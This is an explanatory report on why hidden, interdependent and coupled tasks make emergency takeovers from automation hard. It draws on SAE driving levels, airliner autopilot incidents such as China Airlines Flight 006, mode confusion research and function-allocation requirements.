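# Hidden, interdependent and coupled tasks in automation, and why they undermine emergency takeover

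## What does it mean to take over from automation?

Airliners and a growing number of cars can steer and control their own speed for long stretches. In most of them, an operator (the pilot or driver) still supervises the automation and has to act when it cannot. A takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to the operator. The operator can start one by pressing a button or turning the wheel, the automation can start one by sounding an alert, or a failure can force one. Takeovers matter for safety because many happen when something is already going wrong, and because the operator may have had little to do for some time.

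In *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga argue that the automated cars of their day repeat three design flaws that engineers have fought for nearly 70 years. Designers automate as much as possible without considering what the operator can do or needs. Designers also rely for safety on tasks that are hidden, interdependent and coupled. Finally, they require the operator to take control immediately in an emergency without explicit support, such as an early warning, a display of the system's state or a gradual transfer of control. Canellas and Haga had both researched how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, and they wrote after six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles. Their article is a four-page opinion piece with no experiment, so their claim depends on the strength of the older research and the accident record behind it.

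Canellas and Haga illustrate the flaws with a thought experiment. You and a teammate have an assignment to complete, but only your teammate has seen the instructions. You know only that your teammate may at some point be unable to continue, that you will then have to take over immediately, without notice, and finish the work, and that you will be entirely at fault if the team fails. Would you watch your teammate constantly? At what point would it be easier to do the whole job yourself?

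The example somewhat overstates the difficulty of taking over a car. A driver can see the road and knows how to drive, while the second teammate knows less about the assignment. But the driver does not know what the machine has detected, what it is about to do, or how close it is to disengaging. How much that matters depends on which tasks the machine performs and how they affect the driver's own.

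### Hidden, interdependent and coupled tasks

Canellas and Haga do not define "hidden", "interdependent" or "coupled", and the ordinary meanings of these words overlap. This report therefore uses the working definitions that follow.

A hidden task is work that safety depends on but that the operator does not see or hear about when it matters. Lane centring, for example, steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. A typical system has to find the painted lines with a camera and judge whether they are clear enough to steer by. That judgement is harder on a wet evening on a road with worn paint, but the driver may see the same steering-wheel symbol as on a dry morning. Much other unseen work is not hidden in this sense. For example, a computer times the fuel injection in many engines, but the driver will never have to take over that task.

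Two tasks are interdependent when one needs information, action or timing from the other to succeed. Suppose a car changes lanes by itself once the driver taps the indicator, but leaves the driver to check for traffic coming up behind. The manoeuvre is safe only if the driver checks just before the car moves, because even a careful check is of little use if it comes ten seconds too early.

Tasks are coupled when they act on the same physical or software state, so that doing one changes the other. With lane centring on, the driver and the software both turn the front wheels. A driver who edges over to give a cyclist more room may feel the steering pull back towards the middle of the lane, and if they let go, the car will drift back towards the cyclist. Better information would help with the lane change in the previous example, but it would not remove this pull on the wheel, because the two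 forces add up regardless of what the driver knows.

A single task can be hidden, interdependent and coupled. Lane centring, for example, may drop out halfway round a bend because the camera has lost the lines. Tracking the lines is hidden, because the driver does not see that the camera is losing them. It is interdependent with steering, because the driver needs to know about the problem to start steering in time. The driver's steering is also coupled to the software's, because the driver takes over with the front wheels at whatever angle the software left them.

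### What the automation in an airliner does

Pilots have worked with this kind of arrangement for much longer than drivers, and their automation consists mainly of three systems. An autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail so that the aircraft reaches and holds a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed or a chosen power level. A flight management system is a computer that plans the flight. Pilots enter the route and data such as the aircraft's weight and the expected winds, and it works out the path, with an altitude and a speed for each stretch, and estimates the fuel and the arrival time. It then passes targets to the autopilot and autothrottle, which carry them out.

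An aircraft's autopilot is roughly like lane centring in a car, but it works in three dimensions. The autothrottle resembles cruise control, and the flight management system resembles a navigation unit that could also set the speed for every part of the trip. Only the pilots judge whether the plan is still a good one, while they also talk to air traffic control, look out for weather and check that the aircraft is following its targets.

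How the equipment divides the work also depends on its mode, the setting that determines how the automation behaves and what the operator's inputs do. During a descent, for example, the autopilot may follow a fixed path down while the autothrottle controls the speed. In another mode, the engines stay near idle and the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The two descents can look much alike from the cabin, even though a different system controls the speed in each.

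A takeover in an aircraft can therefore be partial. A pilot who presses the autopilot's disconnect button is flying by hand, but on many aircraft types the autothrottle still controls the engines. The autopilot can also disconnect by itself, for instance when it loses sensor data it needs. In either case, the pilot has to know which tasks they have just taken over and which are still automated.

### The levels of driving automation

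Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks go to the human and which to the machine. For cars, the best-known vocabulary for it comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), sorts driving automation into six levels and gives each a short description in plain words, with a warning that these descriptions are not the formal definitions. The table paraphrases the short descriptions and takes its examples from SAE International's public chart for the previous edition, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

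| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn or step in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest, supervises continually, intervenes when needed | Lane centring, or adaptive cruise control (which also keeps a distance from the car ahead) |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
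| 3 | Drives, under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives, under defined conditions, and deals with its own failures | Need not drive to reduce risk | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions in which a human could | Need not drive | As Level 4, but everywhere |

A level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later in town. The "defined conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature. Engineers call these the operational design domain. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains that Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4 because they drive themselves completely but only within set limits, whereas a Level 5 car could drive without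 such limits.

The levels describe roles, meaning what a person is supposed to do under the system's design, regardless of what they actually do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. That person still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

### Supervising, and answering a request

The most important boundary for takeovers is between Level 2 and Level 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the previous edition of the standard, sets out the duties on each side, starting from the "dynamic driving task". This task covers all the real-time work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and route.

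A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, and it detects only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to do everything else at all times, including supervising the system, intervening as necessary, and judging when it is appropriate to have it switched on. The driver must also perform the entire driving task "immediately" whenever the situation requires it. The system only has to steer, control speed, and disengage as soon as the driver asks. It does not have to warn the driver that it has encountered something it cannot handle. Many cars do give such warnings, but a feature can be at Level 2 without them. Canellas and Haga criticized the same list of system duties in the 2018 edition, and the 2021 wording is almost identical.

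At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its operational design domain, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise it. The system must detect when it is about to leave that domain or has failed, and then issue a "request to intervene", more commonly called a takeover request. According to the 2021 edition of SAE International's standard, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. The person must respond in a timely manner, by driving on or stopping the car safely. Some Level 3 features can stop the car themselves in favourable circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee this.

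The 2021 edition illustrates Level 3 with a car in slow motorway traffic that reaches a crash scene where vehicles are blocking the lane. The system cannot get past, so it issues a request, and the driver takes over and steers around the scene. A Level 2 system in the same car may brake for the obstruction and sound an alert, or it may fail to recognise what is ahead. The driver has to notice the obstruction, work out whether the system will deal with it, decide to step in, and then act. If no warning comes, this is a silent failure, meaning a failure or limit of the automation that the operator must discover unaided.

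The two cases also differ in when the driver's time budget starts. This budget is the time from the first cue or request to the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. With a takeover request, it starts with a signal meant to get the driver's attention. For a driver whose job is to supervise, it starts with the first visible sign of trouble, such as a row of brake lights, even if the driver isn't looking.

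However, the 2021 edition also expects a Level 3 user to notice evident failures in the rest of the vehicle, such as a broken suspension component, which may not trigger a takeover request. So users who are allowed to stop watching the road still have to pay attention to how the car feels.

Drivers are now far more likely to meet the Level 2 version. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. High cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions made the systems hard to justify. Hands-free systems that the industry markets as "Level 2+" are spreading instead, although SAE International defines no such level. A driver using one may let go of the wheel on some roads but must keep supervising.

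Researchers say such a driver can fall "out of the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a person watches a system, acts on it, sees the result and adjusts. Operators are out of the loop when they no longer act on the system, or follow its state, closely enough to control it. Level 3 permits this by design and uses the takeover request to bring the driver back. Level 2 requires the driver to supervise the whole time, but Canellas and Haga argue that drivers whose only work is to monitor will drift out of the loop anyway, even though they are officially still in it.

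## How does automation hide tasks from the operator?

Even an attentive operator can miss work that the automation is doing if nothing they normally look at changes. This can happen in four ways. The automation may counteract a growing fault so well that the fault has no obvious effect. It may change mode without a command from the operator. It may include a function that nobody has described to the operator. Or the design may rely on the operator to check something that nobody has told them to check.

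### Silent compensation

Automatic control cancels disturbances. If someone leaves a window open in winter, a thermostat runs the heating harder and the room stays warm, so the occupants may not notice the window until the fuel bill arrives. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in the same way, by holding the variables steady so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control.

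Automation can camouflage a fault by compensating for its effects, so operators may not know that they need to take over. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than decline gradually, because a sudden, complete breakdown is easier to spot. She also thought they should monitor the variables they control for unusual movement. Bainbridge is better known for pointing out that operators lose skills they no longer practise, which affects how well they take over.

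In an example with invented numbers, a disturbance is pushing an aircraft into a roll and grows by 0.5 units a minute. The autopilot can counter at most 10 units, which is its compensation limit.

| Minutes since the fault began | Disturbance | Autopilot's correction | Remainder, visible as a roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

For 20 minutes, the aircraft flies level, and a pilot who watches only its flight path sees no sign of trouble. If the autopilot then disconnects, its correction disappears and the pilot must correct all 10 units at once. Even if the autopilot stays on, the roll is misleading. Two minutes later the pilot sees a roll of 1 unit, although the disturbance is 11 units.

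An alert at 4 units would come after 8 minutes and leave 12 minutes before the limit. In general, the warning time is (*L* − *A*) / *g*, where *L* is the compensation limit, *A* is the level that triggers the alert and *g* is the rate of growth. If the disturbance grew by 2.5 units a minute, the same alert would leave only 2.4 minutes.

### China Airlines Flight 006

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used three aviation cases to argue that the trouble with automation is poor feedback. In one, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine in 1985. In Norman's account, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause and act. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

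The official investigation supports much of this account, but the crew knew more than Norman suggests. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) says the flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding and told the captain it had failed. But the captain did not realise how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the wings level.

An engine failure on the right makes the nose swing to the right and the right wing drop. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only roll the aircraft the other way with control surfaces on the wings, and as it did so, the control wheel in front of each pilot turned to the left. The flight recorder captured the sequence:

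| Time | Event | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Three engines speed up; the fourth does not keep pace | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:42 | The fourth engine fails completely | About 7° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | The autopilot reaches its limit | 22.9° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | The aircraft rolls through level towards the right | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | The roll continues | About 22° left | 23° right |
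| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | About 20° left | 64° right |

Until almost 10:14, the attitude indicator showed the wings level or banked slightly left, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. The captain was worried about the falling airspeed, but only the control wheel showed that the aircraft was becoming harder to control. The captain was not holding the wheel and did not check it during the regular instrument scan. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

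The autopilot corrected for the dead engine without using the rudder, so the aircraft flew slightly sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the wheel returned to centre within 3 to 4 seconds, removing the correction. The aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet in the next half minute. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

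Norman and the NTSB disagree about whether the crew had enough time. The NTSB counted from the engine trouble and found "more than enough", since control was not lost until more than three minutes later. Boeing's training procedure for those minutes was to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot. Norman counted from when the autopilot reached its limit, only 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it. So the crew had enough time if they treated the engine failure as their cue to take over, but very little if they waited for the aircraft to behave strangely.

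An alert would have helped less here than in the invented example. Set at the same 40% of the limit, or about 9 degrees of wheel, it would have sounded around when the engine failed completely, about a minute before the autopilot reached its limit.

From 10:13:58, the attitude instrument, directly beside the airspeed indicator that the captain was watching, showed a growing bank to the right. The captain did not notice the bank until disconnecting the autopilot. Because the instrument displayed the bank, silent compensation does not explain why the captain missed it in the final minute. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

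### The fuel leak and the silent captain

Norman's second example of silent compensation, in which the crew caught the problem in time, comes from a voluntary report that the captain of a three-engine airliner filed with NASA in 1987. Soon after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer (the flight engineer) noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, although all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot at the captain's request, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the fuel on the two sides was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

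The autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance by turning the wheel. Three people could see the wheel, but none of them noticed until the fuel gauge prompted them to look. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the report of the incident. A single re-enactment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the original crew were not unusually careless.

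Norman compares a captain handing control to an autopilot with a captain handing it to a first officer. An autopilot that has to correct more and more will keep doing so without alerting the crew. A first officer flying by hand would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Such a remark can help even without a diagnosis. On the fuel-leak flight, the second officer could not explain the gauge reading, but mentioning it was enough to start the search. Norman's comparison is a thought experiment, and he did not test whether a first officer would notice such a slow change and speak up.

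Norman's remaining case shows that human colleagues can be silent too. In June 1979, a small airliner from New York was approaching Hyannis, Massachusetts, at night with two pilots and eight passengers, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The first officer told the captain that the approach was too low, but the captain did not reply. Airline rules required a reply, but this captain hardly ever gave one and often flew low. He was president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The captain was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. The aircraft crashed, and only the captain died.

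Although no automation was flying, normal and abnormal operation looked alike to the first officer, as they do to a pilot supervising an autopilot. United Airlines had found something similar when it asked captains to feign quiet incapacitation during simulated approaches. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

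The Hyannis case supports Norman's claim that this kind of failure can happen without automation. But it also shows that information is not always enough to prompt a takeover. The investigators said the steep descent and high speed should have alarmed the first officer even without a reply, and United's study found that first officers were reluctant to take control from a captain.

### Mode changes that nobody commanded

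Automation can hide a growing disturbance by silently compensating for it while staying in the same mode. It can also change modes without the operator noticing, even when there is no fault, so the operator continues to supervise it as if it were still in the old mode.

David Woods and Nadine Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together their studies of airline pilots, including surveys, incident reports and simulator experiments. They use the term "automation surprise" for a situation in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The risk is greatest when three conditions occur together:

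- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the operator.
- The operator's understanding of how it works has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Each condition makes the others more dangerous. An uncommanded change does little harm if the pilots know the rule that produces it and can predict it. If they do not know the rule, a clear display may still reveal the change. Without that knowledge or a clear display, the first sign is usually the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. The pilots may then have too little time to recover.

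Some mode changes are indirect, meaning the automation makes them based on its internal logic, its sensors and its interpretation of earlier inputs. An input may take effect several minutes after the pilot enters it. Airliners display the current mode, usually as a short label near the edge of the main flight display, but pilots told Woods and Sarter that they can miss changes unless they stare at the label. A pilot who misses a change may then make a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one.

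### Does the display contain enough information?

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal way to check for such problems in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). Their test compares the machine's actual behaviour with what an operator could work out from the display and the training material. The analyst needs four things:

1. a list of the machine's internal states and the events that move it from one to another
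2. what the display shows in each state
3. the operator's model of the machine, taken from manuals and training
4. the differences between states that matter for the operator's task

The analyst then runs the machine and the operator's model side by side through every possible sequence of events. The design passes if the operator can always tell which task-relevant condition the machine is in, and which one it will enter after the next event.

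Suppose a lane-centring system follows the painted lines. If its camera can't detect them, it follows the car ahead. If that car then leaves the lane, the system switches off. The dashboard shows a green steering wheel whether the system is following the lines or the car, and a grey one when it is off.

| Internal state | Symbol | Camera loses the lines | Car ahead leaves the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
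| Following the lines | Green | Changes to following the car | Keeps following the lines |
| Following the car | Green | No change | Switches off |
| Off | Grey | No change | No change |

When the driver sees a green symbol and the car ahead changes lanes, the system may keep steering or switch off, depending on a state that the symbol does not show. The design fails the test because the same display and the same visible event can lead to two different outcomes, and the driver could not tell which to expect by watching the dashboard more closely.

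A blue symbol for "following the car" would fix this by showing the driver when the camera had lost the lines, though the driver still could not predict when that would happen. If the car ahead left, steering would continue under a green symbol and stop under a blue one. The display would not have to show everything, however. If the system behaved identically whether it tracked one line or both, the driver would not need separate symbols for the two.

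Manuals and training can also fail the test by leaving out a change that the operator can trigger, or by describing one that the machine will not make. Passing the test shows that the information is sufficient in principle, but a busy driver may still miss a small symbol turning from green to blue, or forget what blue means.

### Functions that nobody described

Operators cannot interpret a function's effects correctly if they do not know it exists. On 27 December 1991, ice from the wings damaged both engines of a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) airliner shortly after take-off from Stockholm. The engines began to surge, meaning the airflow through them broke down. Reducing power can stop a surge, but Automatic Thrust Restoration, a function the pilots did not know about, was increasing it. *The Christmas Miracle*, on the aviation-safety site Fear of Landing, recounts that the surges became more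 intense and both engines eventually failed. The pilots made an emergency landing in a field, and everyone survived.

Swedish investigators called the pilots' ignorance of the function a serious deficiency in flight safety. It activated without a special indication, so the pilots could easily miss it. SAS did not know about the function either, although the manufacturer's manuals described it. After ice damaged the engines, the pilots had to handle the emergency while software they did not know about counteracted their actions. Similarly, Boeing later left MCAS, software that could push the nose down, out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals.

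Smaller gaps of this kind are a normal part of airline training. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a set of basic modes and left them to learn the others on regular flights, so a pilot could first encounter a mode with passengers on board. Airlines also disagreed about which modes were basic.

### Monitoring duties that nobody stated

Sometimes a design is safe only if the operator checks something, but nobody tells them to check it. The autopilot on Flight 006 could not use the rudder, so someone had to watch how far it was turning the control wheel. Boeing's manual mentioned the wheel only in its instructions for engine failure. On the fuel-leak flight, the engines were running normally, so an instruction tied to engine failure would not have led anyone to check the wheel.

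Drivers have similar duties. Under SAE International's standard, Level 2 drivers are responsible for judging when to use the automation. But they have to work out for themselves that, for lane centring, this includes judging how well the camera can detect the lane lines.

Operators cannot always perform such a duty, even when they are told about it. Bainbridge notes that engineers often install a computer precisely because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person can. An operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. On Flight 006, the results looked acceptable until the autopilot had reached its limit.

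### Is poor feedback the real fault?

Norman argues that the problem with the automation of the time was its awkward intermediate level of capability, rather than the amount of it, which critics often blame. It could take over the pilots' routine work, but it could neither handle every abnormal situation nor keep the pilots informed as a colleague would. Designers could solve the problem by making the automation either simpler or more intelligent. They tend to neglect feedback because the automation works without it. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft level even if nobody knows how much correction this takes.

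However, Norman acknowledges that the information was technically available in all three cases. The control wheel turned on both airliners, and the Hyannis captain's silence was also evidence. A problem can therefore be hidden even when information about it is available.

Woods and Sarter offer a better criterion by distinguishing the availability of data from "observability", which depends on how much mental work people need to extract meaning from the data. By their test, a good set of displays helps operators notice things they were not looking for. The control wheel failed this test because a pilot had to think of looking at it, remember its normal position and then work out why it had moved. A task can therefore be hidden even when the relevant data are displayed, depending partly on what else the operator is doing.

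Poor feedback in this sense explains the fuel leak and the first part of Flight 006 well. It is a less convincing explanation for the last minute of Flight 006, when a standard instrument clearly showed the bank, or for Hyannis, where the first officer noticed the low approach but did not take control.

The accident record is also consistent with the complaint that there is too much automation. The NTSB thought that the captain of Flight 006 would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to turn the wheel to keep the wings level. This would have given him the missing feedback, but also more work during an engine failure. Norman also accepts that removing some automation can be a solution.

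Norman preferred automation that reports its own difficulties, but designers in 1989 did not know how to build it. He thought that any competent programmer could write a monitor for a leaking tank or an unusually turned wheel, but that nobody knew how to write one for a problem no one had foreseen. Displays of how hard the automation is working avoid some of this difficulty because they do not need to identify the cause. Designers still have to decide when that effort deserves the operator's attention. Woods and Sarter warn that simple alarms often sound too early or too late, and that a signal for every automatic correction would probably distract pilots more than it helped them.

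## How do the tasks of human and machine depend on each other?

Better displays can reveal hidden tasks, but they do not remove the coupling between tasks. Canellas and Haga's complaint about hidden, coupled tasks draws on *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), a literature review by Feigh and Pritchett, two aerospace engineers at Georgia Tech. Feigh and Pritchett argue that many activities in complex, fast-changing work are interdependent and heavily coupled, and that the couplings may be hidden. Their example is a pilot who flies by hand while the autothrottle controls the engines.

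### Pitch and thrust

The division of work looks clean. The pilot uses the control column to move the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that changes the aircraft's pitch, meaning how far the nose points up or down. The autothrottle holds a target speed. Neither uses the other's controls, but each one's actions change what the other has to do:

1. The pilot pulls back on the column to climb, and the nose rises.
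2. Climbing uses up energy, so the aircraft slows down.
3. The autothrottle detects that the speed is below its target and increases thrust.
4. On an airliner with engines under the wings, the extra thrust pushes the nose up further.
5. The pilot pushes the column forward to bring the nose back to the intended pitch.
6. If the nose goes too low, the aircraft speeds up, the autothrottle reduces thrust, and the nose drops further.

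A standard equation of flight shows why the two tasks cannot be independent:

(*T* − *D*) / *W* = sin *γ* + (1/*g*) × (rate of change of speed)

Here *T* is thrust, *D* is drag, *W* is the aircraft's weight, *γ* is the angle of climb and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The left side is the spare thrust, which the aircraft can use to climb or to gain speed. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at a steady speed when the pilot begins a 3° climb. If thrust and drag stay the same, the aircraft loses about 1 knot every second. To prevent this, the autothrottle has to add thrust equal to about 5% of the aircraft's weight, and the added thrust disturbs the pitch.

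Pilots make such corrections all the time, usually without difficulty, and the autothrottle saves them work. They know that pitch and thrust affect each other, but a designer can miss the consequences, because a list that assigns pitch to the pilot and speed to the autothrottle does not show the link. Feigh and Pritchett therefore recommend studying how a division of work behaves over time. A companion paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014), adds that some problems with tightly coupled work may appear only in a detailed simulation or in real operations.

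Speed and steering are similarly coupled when a car follows a bend. At speed *v* on a bend of radius *r*, the car needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. Suppose the driver controls the speed while lane centring steers, and the system can produce at most 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. A bend with a radius of 250 metres requires 2.5 m/s² at 90 km/h but 3.6 m/s² at 108 km/h, so a driver who speeds up by a fifth pushes the steering system beyond its limit.

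Coupling is most dangerous when the operator and the automation have opposite targets. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a Georgia Tech report to NASA, describes how this led to the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. The first officer accidentally selected the go-around mode, which abandons a landing by adding thrust and raising the nose. The captain noticed and called out the mode, but the first officer left it engaged and pushed on the controls to keep descending. This moved the elevators one way while the autopilot moved the larger tail surface in front of them the other way. The first officer felt strong resistance but did not realise that it came from the autopilot. The crew knew which mode was on but did not understand how it was working against the first officer's inputs.

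### Different meanings of "coupling"

For Feigh and Pritchett, coupling connects the actions of the human and the machine through the work itself. In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), NASA researcher Charles Billings treats it as a property of the automation. He links many incidents and a few serious accidents to the automation's complexity, autonomy, coupling and opacity (inadequate feedback to the operator). This kind of coupling can connect two automated functions without any human action between them. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 in 2009, for example, the autothrottle idled the engines while the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path.

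The sociologist Charles Perrow had already given "coupling" a broader meaning in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants, chemical plants and other hazardous systems. For Perrow, a tightly coupled system has little slack. Its processes cannot be delayed, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. He used a separate term, interactive complexity, for connections that people did not plan or cannot readily see. A hidden coupling between pilot and autothrottle is therefore closer to his interactive complexity than to his tight coupling.

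The difference between physical coupling and Perrow's tight coupling matters for takeovers. Pitch and thrust affect each other in the same way at 35,000 feet and at 500 feet. A pilot who notices at 35,000 feet that the aircraft is getting too slow can usually lower the nose and trade height for speed, but at 500 feet there is almost no height to trade. The second situation is much more tightly coupled in Perrow's terms because the pilot has so little time and room to correct a mistake.

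### Taskwork and teamwork

Dividing work between a human and a machine creates new work. Feigh and Pritchett call the activities that achieve the team's goals "taskwork" and the activities that coordinate the team's members "teamwork". Controlling an aircraft's speed is taskwork. When the autothrottle does it, the pilot has to enter a target speed, change it when air traffic control asks, and check that the aircraft is following it. This teamwork would be unnecessary if the pilot moved the throttles by hand.

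Automation can reduce a pilot's work by replacing a frequent task with an occasional one. In an illustration by Johnson, a pilot controlling the speed by hand makes an adjustment every 2 seconds. With the automation in control, the pilot spends about 2 seconds entering a new target once a minute or after an instruction from air traffic control. But the pilot still has to monitor the result, and entering data takes more time when plans change. If a controller reroutes the aircraft, the crew may have to reprogram the flight management system while answering the controller and looking for new charts.

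An operator who hands over a task can lose information that came with doing it by hand, as happened on Flight 006. When lane centring steers, for example, the driver has to check the car's position in the lane as a separate task. Automating a task may therefore save less work than the task used to require.

Human colleagues reduce the effort of teamwork by anticipating what others need to know and waiting for a good moment to interrupt. Feigh and Pritchett describe automation as "clumsy" when it interrupts people unduly, because it usually cannot detect whether they would benefit from an interruption. It also has no sense of responsibility and does not worry about the consequences of a mistake. A human colleague in an unfamiliar situation generally keeps trying to find a solution, whereas automation may stop working properly outside the conditions its designers planned for.

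### Leftover allocation

Designers often begin by asking what a machine can do. Under leftover allocation, they automate as many functions as the technology permits and give the human the rest. The US airline industry once favoured something close to this. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, quotes the Air Transport Association of America as saying that in the 1970s and early 1980s "the concept of automating as much as possible was considered ...". Airlines expected it to reduce pilots' workload and increase safety. The association reported that many of these benefits had been achieved, but had come to doubt that maximum automation was always appropriate.

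Machines tend to get the routine work in well-defined conditions, which leaves humans with monitoring and unusual situations. These leftover tasks may have little in common, so the information needed for one does not help with the next. Feigh and Pritchett argue that people instead need coherent roles, meaning sets of tasks that draw on shared information and serve a purpose they can understand. Someone with such a role can adjust how they work when circumstances change.

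Designers can also compare abilities and give each task to whichever agent, human or machine, does it better. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a well-known list of human and machine strengths in 1951. *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that most methods still rely mainly on this comparison and treat cost, regulations and workers' health and safety as secondary. But deciding task by task can leave the human with an equally incoherent set. Fitts also suggested that machines should monitor people, the reverse of what most automated aircraft and cars require.

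The case against giving people whatever tasks are left over after automation can hold even if automation did not make flying more dangerous overall. In 1991, Billings found no evidence that highly automated aircraft had made airline travel less safe, and some evidence that safety had improved. The worry was a new class of accidents in which the interaction between the crew and the automation had played a part.

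### Five requirements for dividing work

Feigh and Pritchett do not believe that one division of work is best for all operations. They propose five requirements that any division should meet:

1. Each human or machine must be capable of every function it receives.
2. Each must be capable of performing its whole set of functions under realistic conditions.
3. The division must work with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
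4. The division must suit the way the work changes over time, including when something unexpected happens.
5. Designers should choose the division deliberately, preferably before they develop the technology and its displays.

The first requirement is stricter than it looks. Designers may consider a machine capable of a function because it performs well in expected conditions, a lower standard than they would apply to a human colleague. They may also consider only who carries out a task (authority) and forget who answers for the result (responsibility). If the machine has the authority but the human is responsible, the human has to monitor the machine, and this extra task counts towards the second and third requirements.

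The fifth requirement exists partly because reassigning tasks between human and machine may be too expensive once a manufacturer has built the equipment. Procedures and training then have to make up for a poor division of work. For instance, instructing pilots to watch the control wheel after an engine failure costs much less than building an autopilot that can also move the rudder.

Feigh and Pritchett derived the requirements from earlier research and did not run an experiment of their own. The requirements also leave much to the designer's judgement, such as how much teamwork is reasonable.

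### Why tasks that work separately can fail together

A task list can meet the first requirement and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose a controller gives an aircraft a new route, and the crew has 40 seconds to follow it. The times here are invented:

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Reply to the controller | 5 seconds |
| Enter the new route | 25 seconds |
| Check that the aircraft is following it | 10 seconds |
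| Find the new chart | 15 seconds |

Each task alone fits easily into the 40 seconds available, but one pilot doing them in turn needs 55. Two pilots can finish in exactly 40 seconds if one finds the chart while the other does everything else. If they first spend 5 seconds agreeing who will do what, they finish too late. Their average workload over the whole flight might still be low.

The pilot can't do the check until the new route is in the computer, so a pilot with nothing else to do may still have to wait. Interdependent tasks can therefore miss a deadline even when no one is busy, and working faster does not always help.

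Coupled tasks can also conflict physically. Suppose the drag on a descending aircraft is one eighteenth of its weight, and its idling engines produce almost no thrust. By the equation above, the aircraft holds a steady speed only when descending at about 3.2°. If the pilot follows a 5° path, the aircraft gains about 0.6 knots every second. The autothrottle cannot prevent this, because the thrust is already at its minimum. Either target can be met separately, but the aircraft cannot follow the 5° path and hold its speed at the same time.

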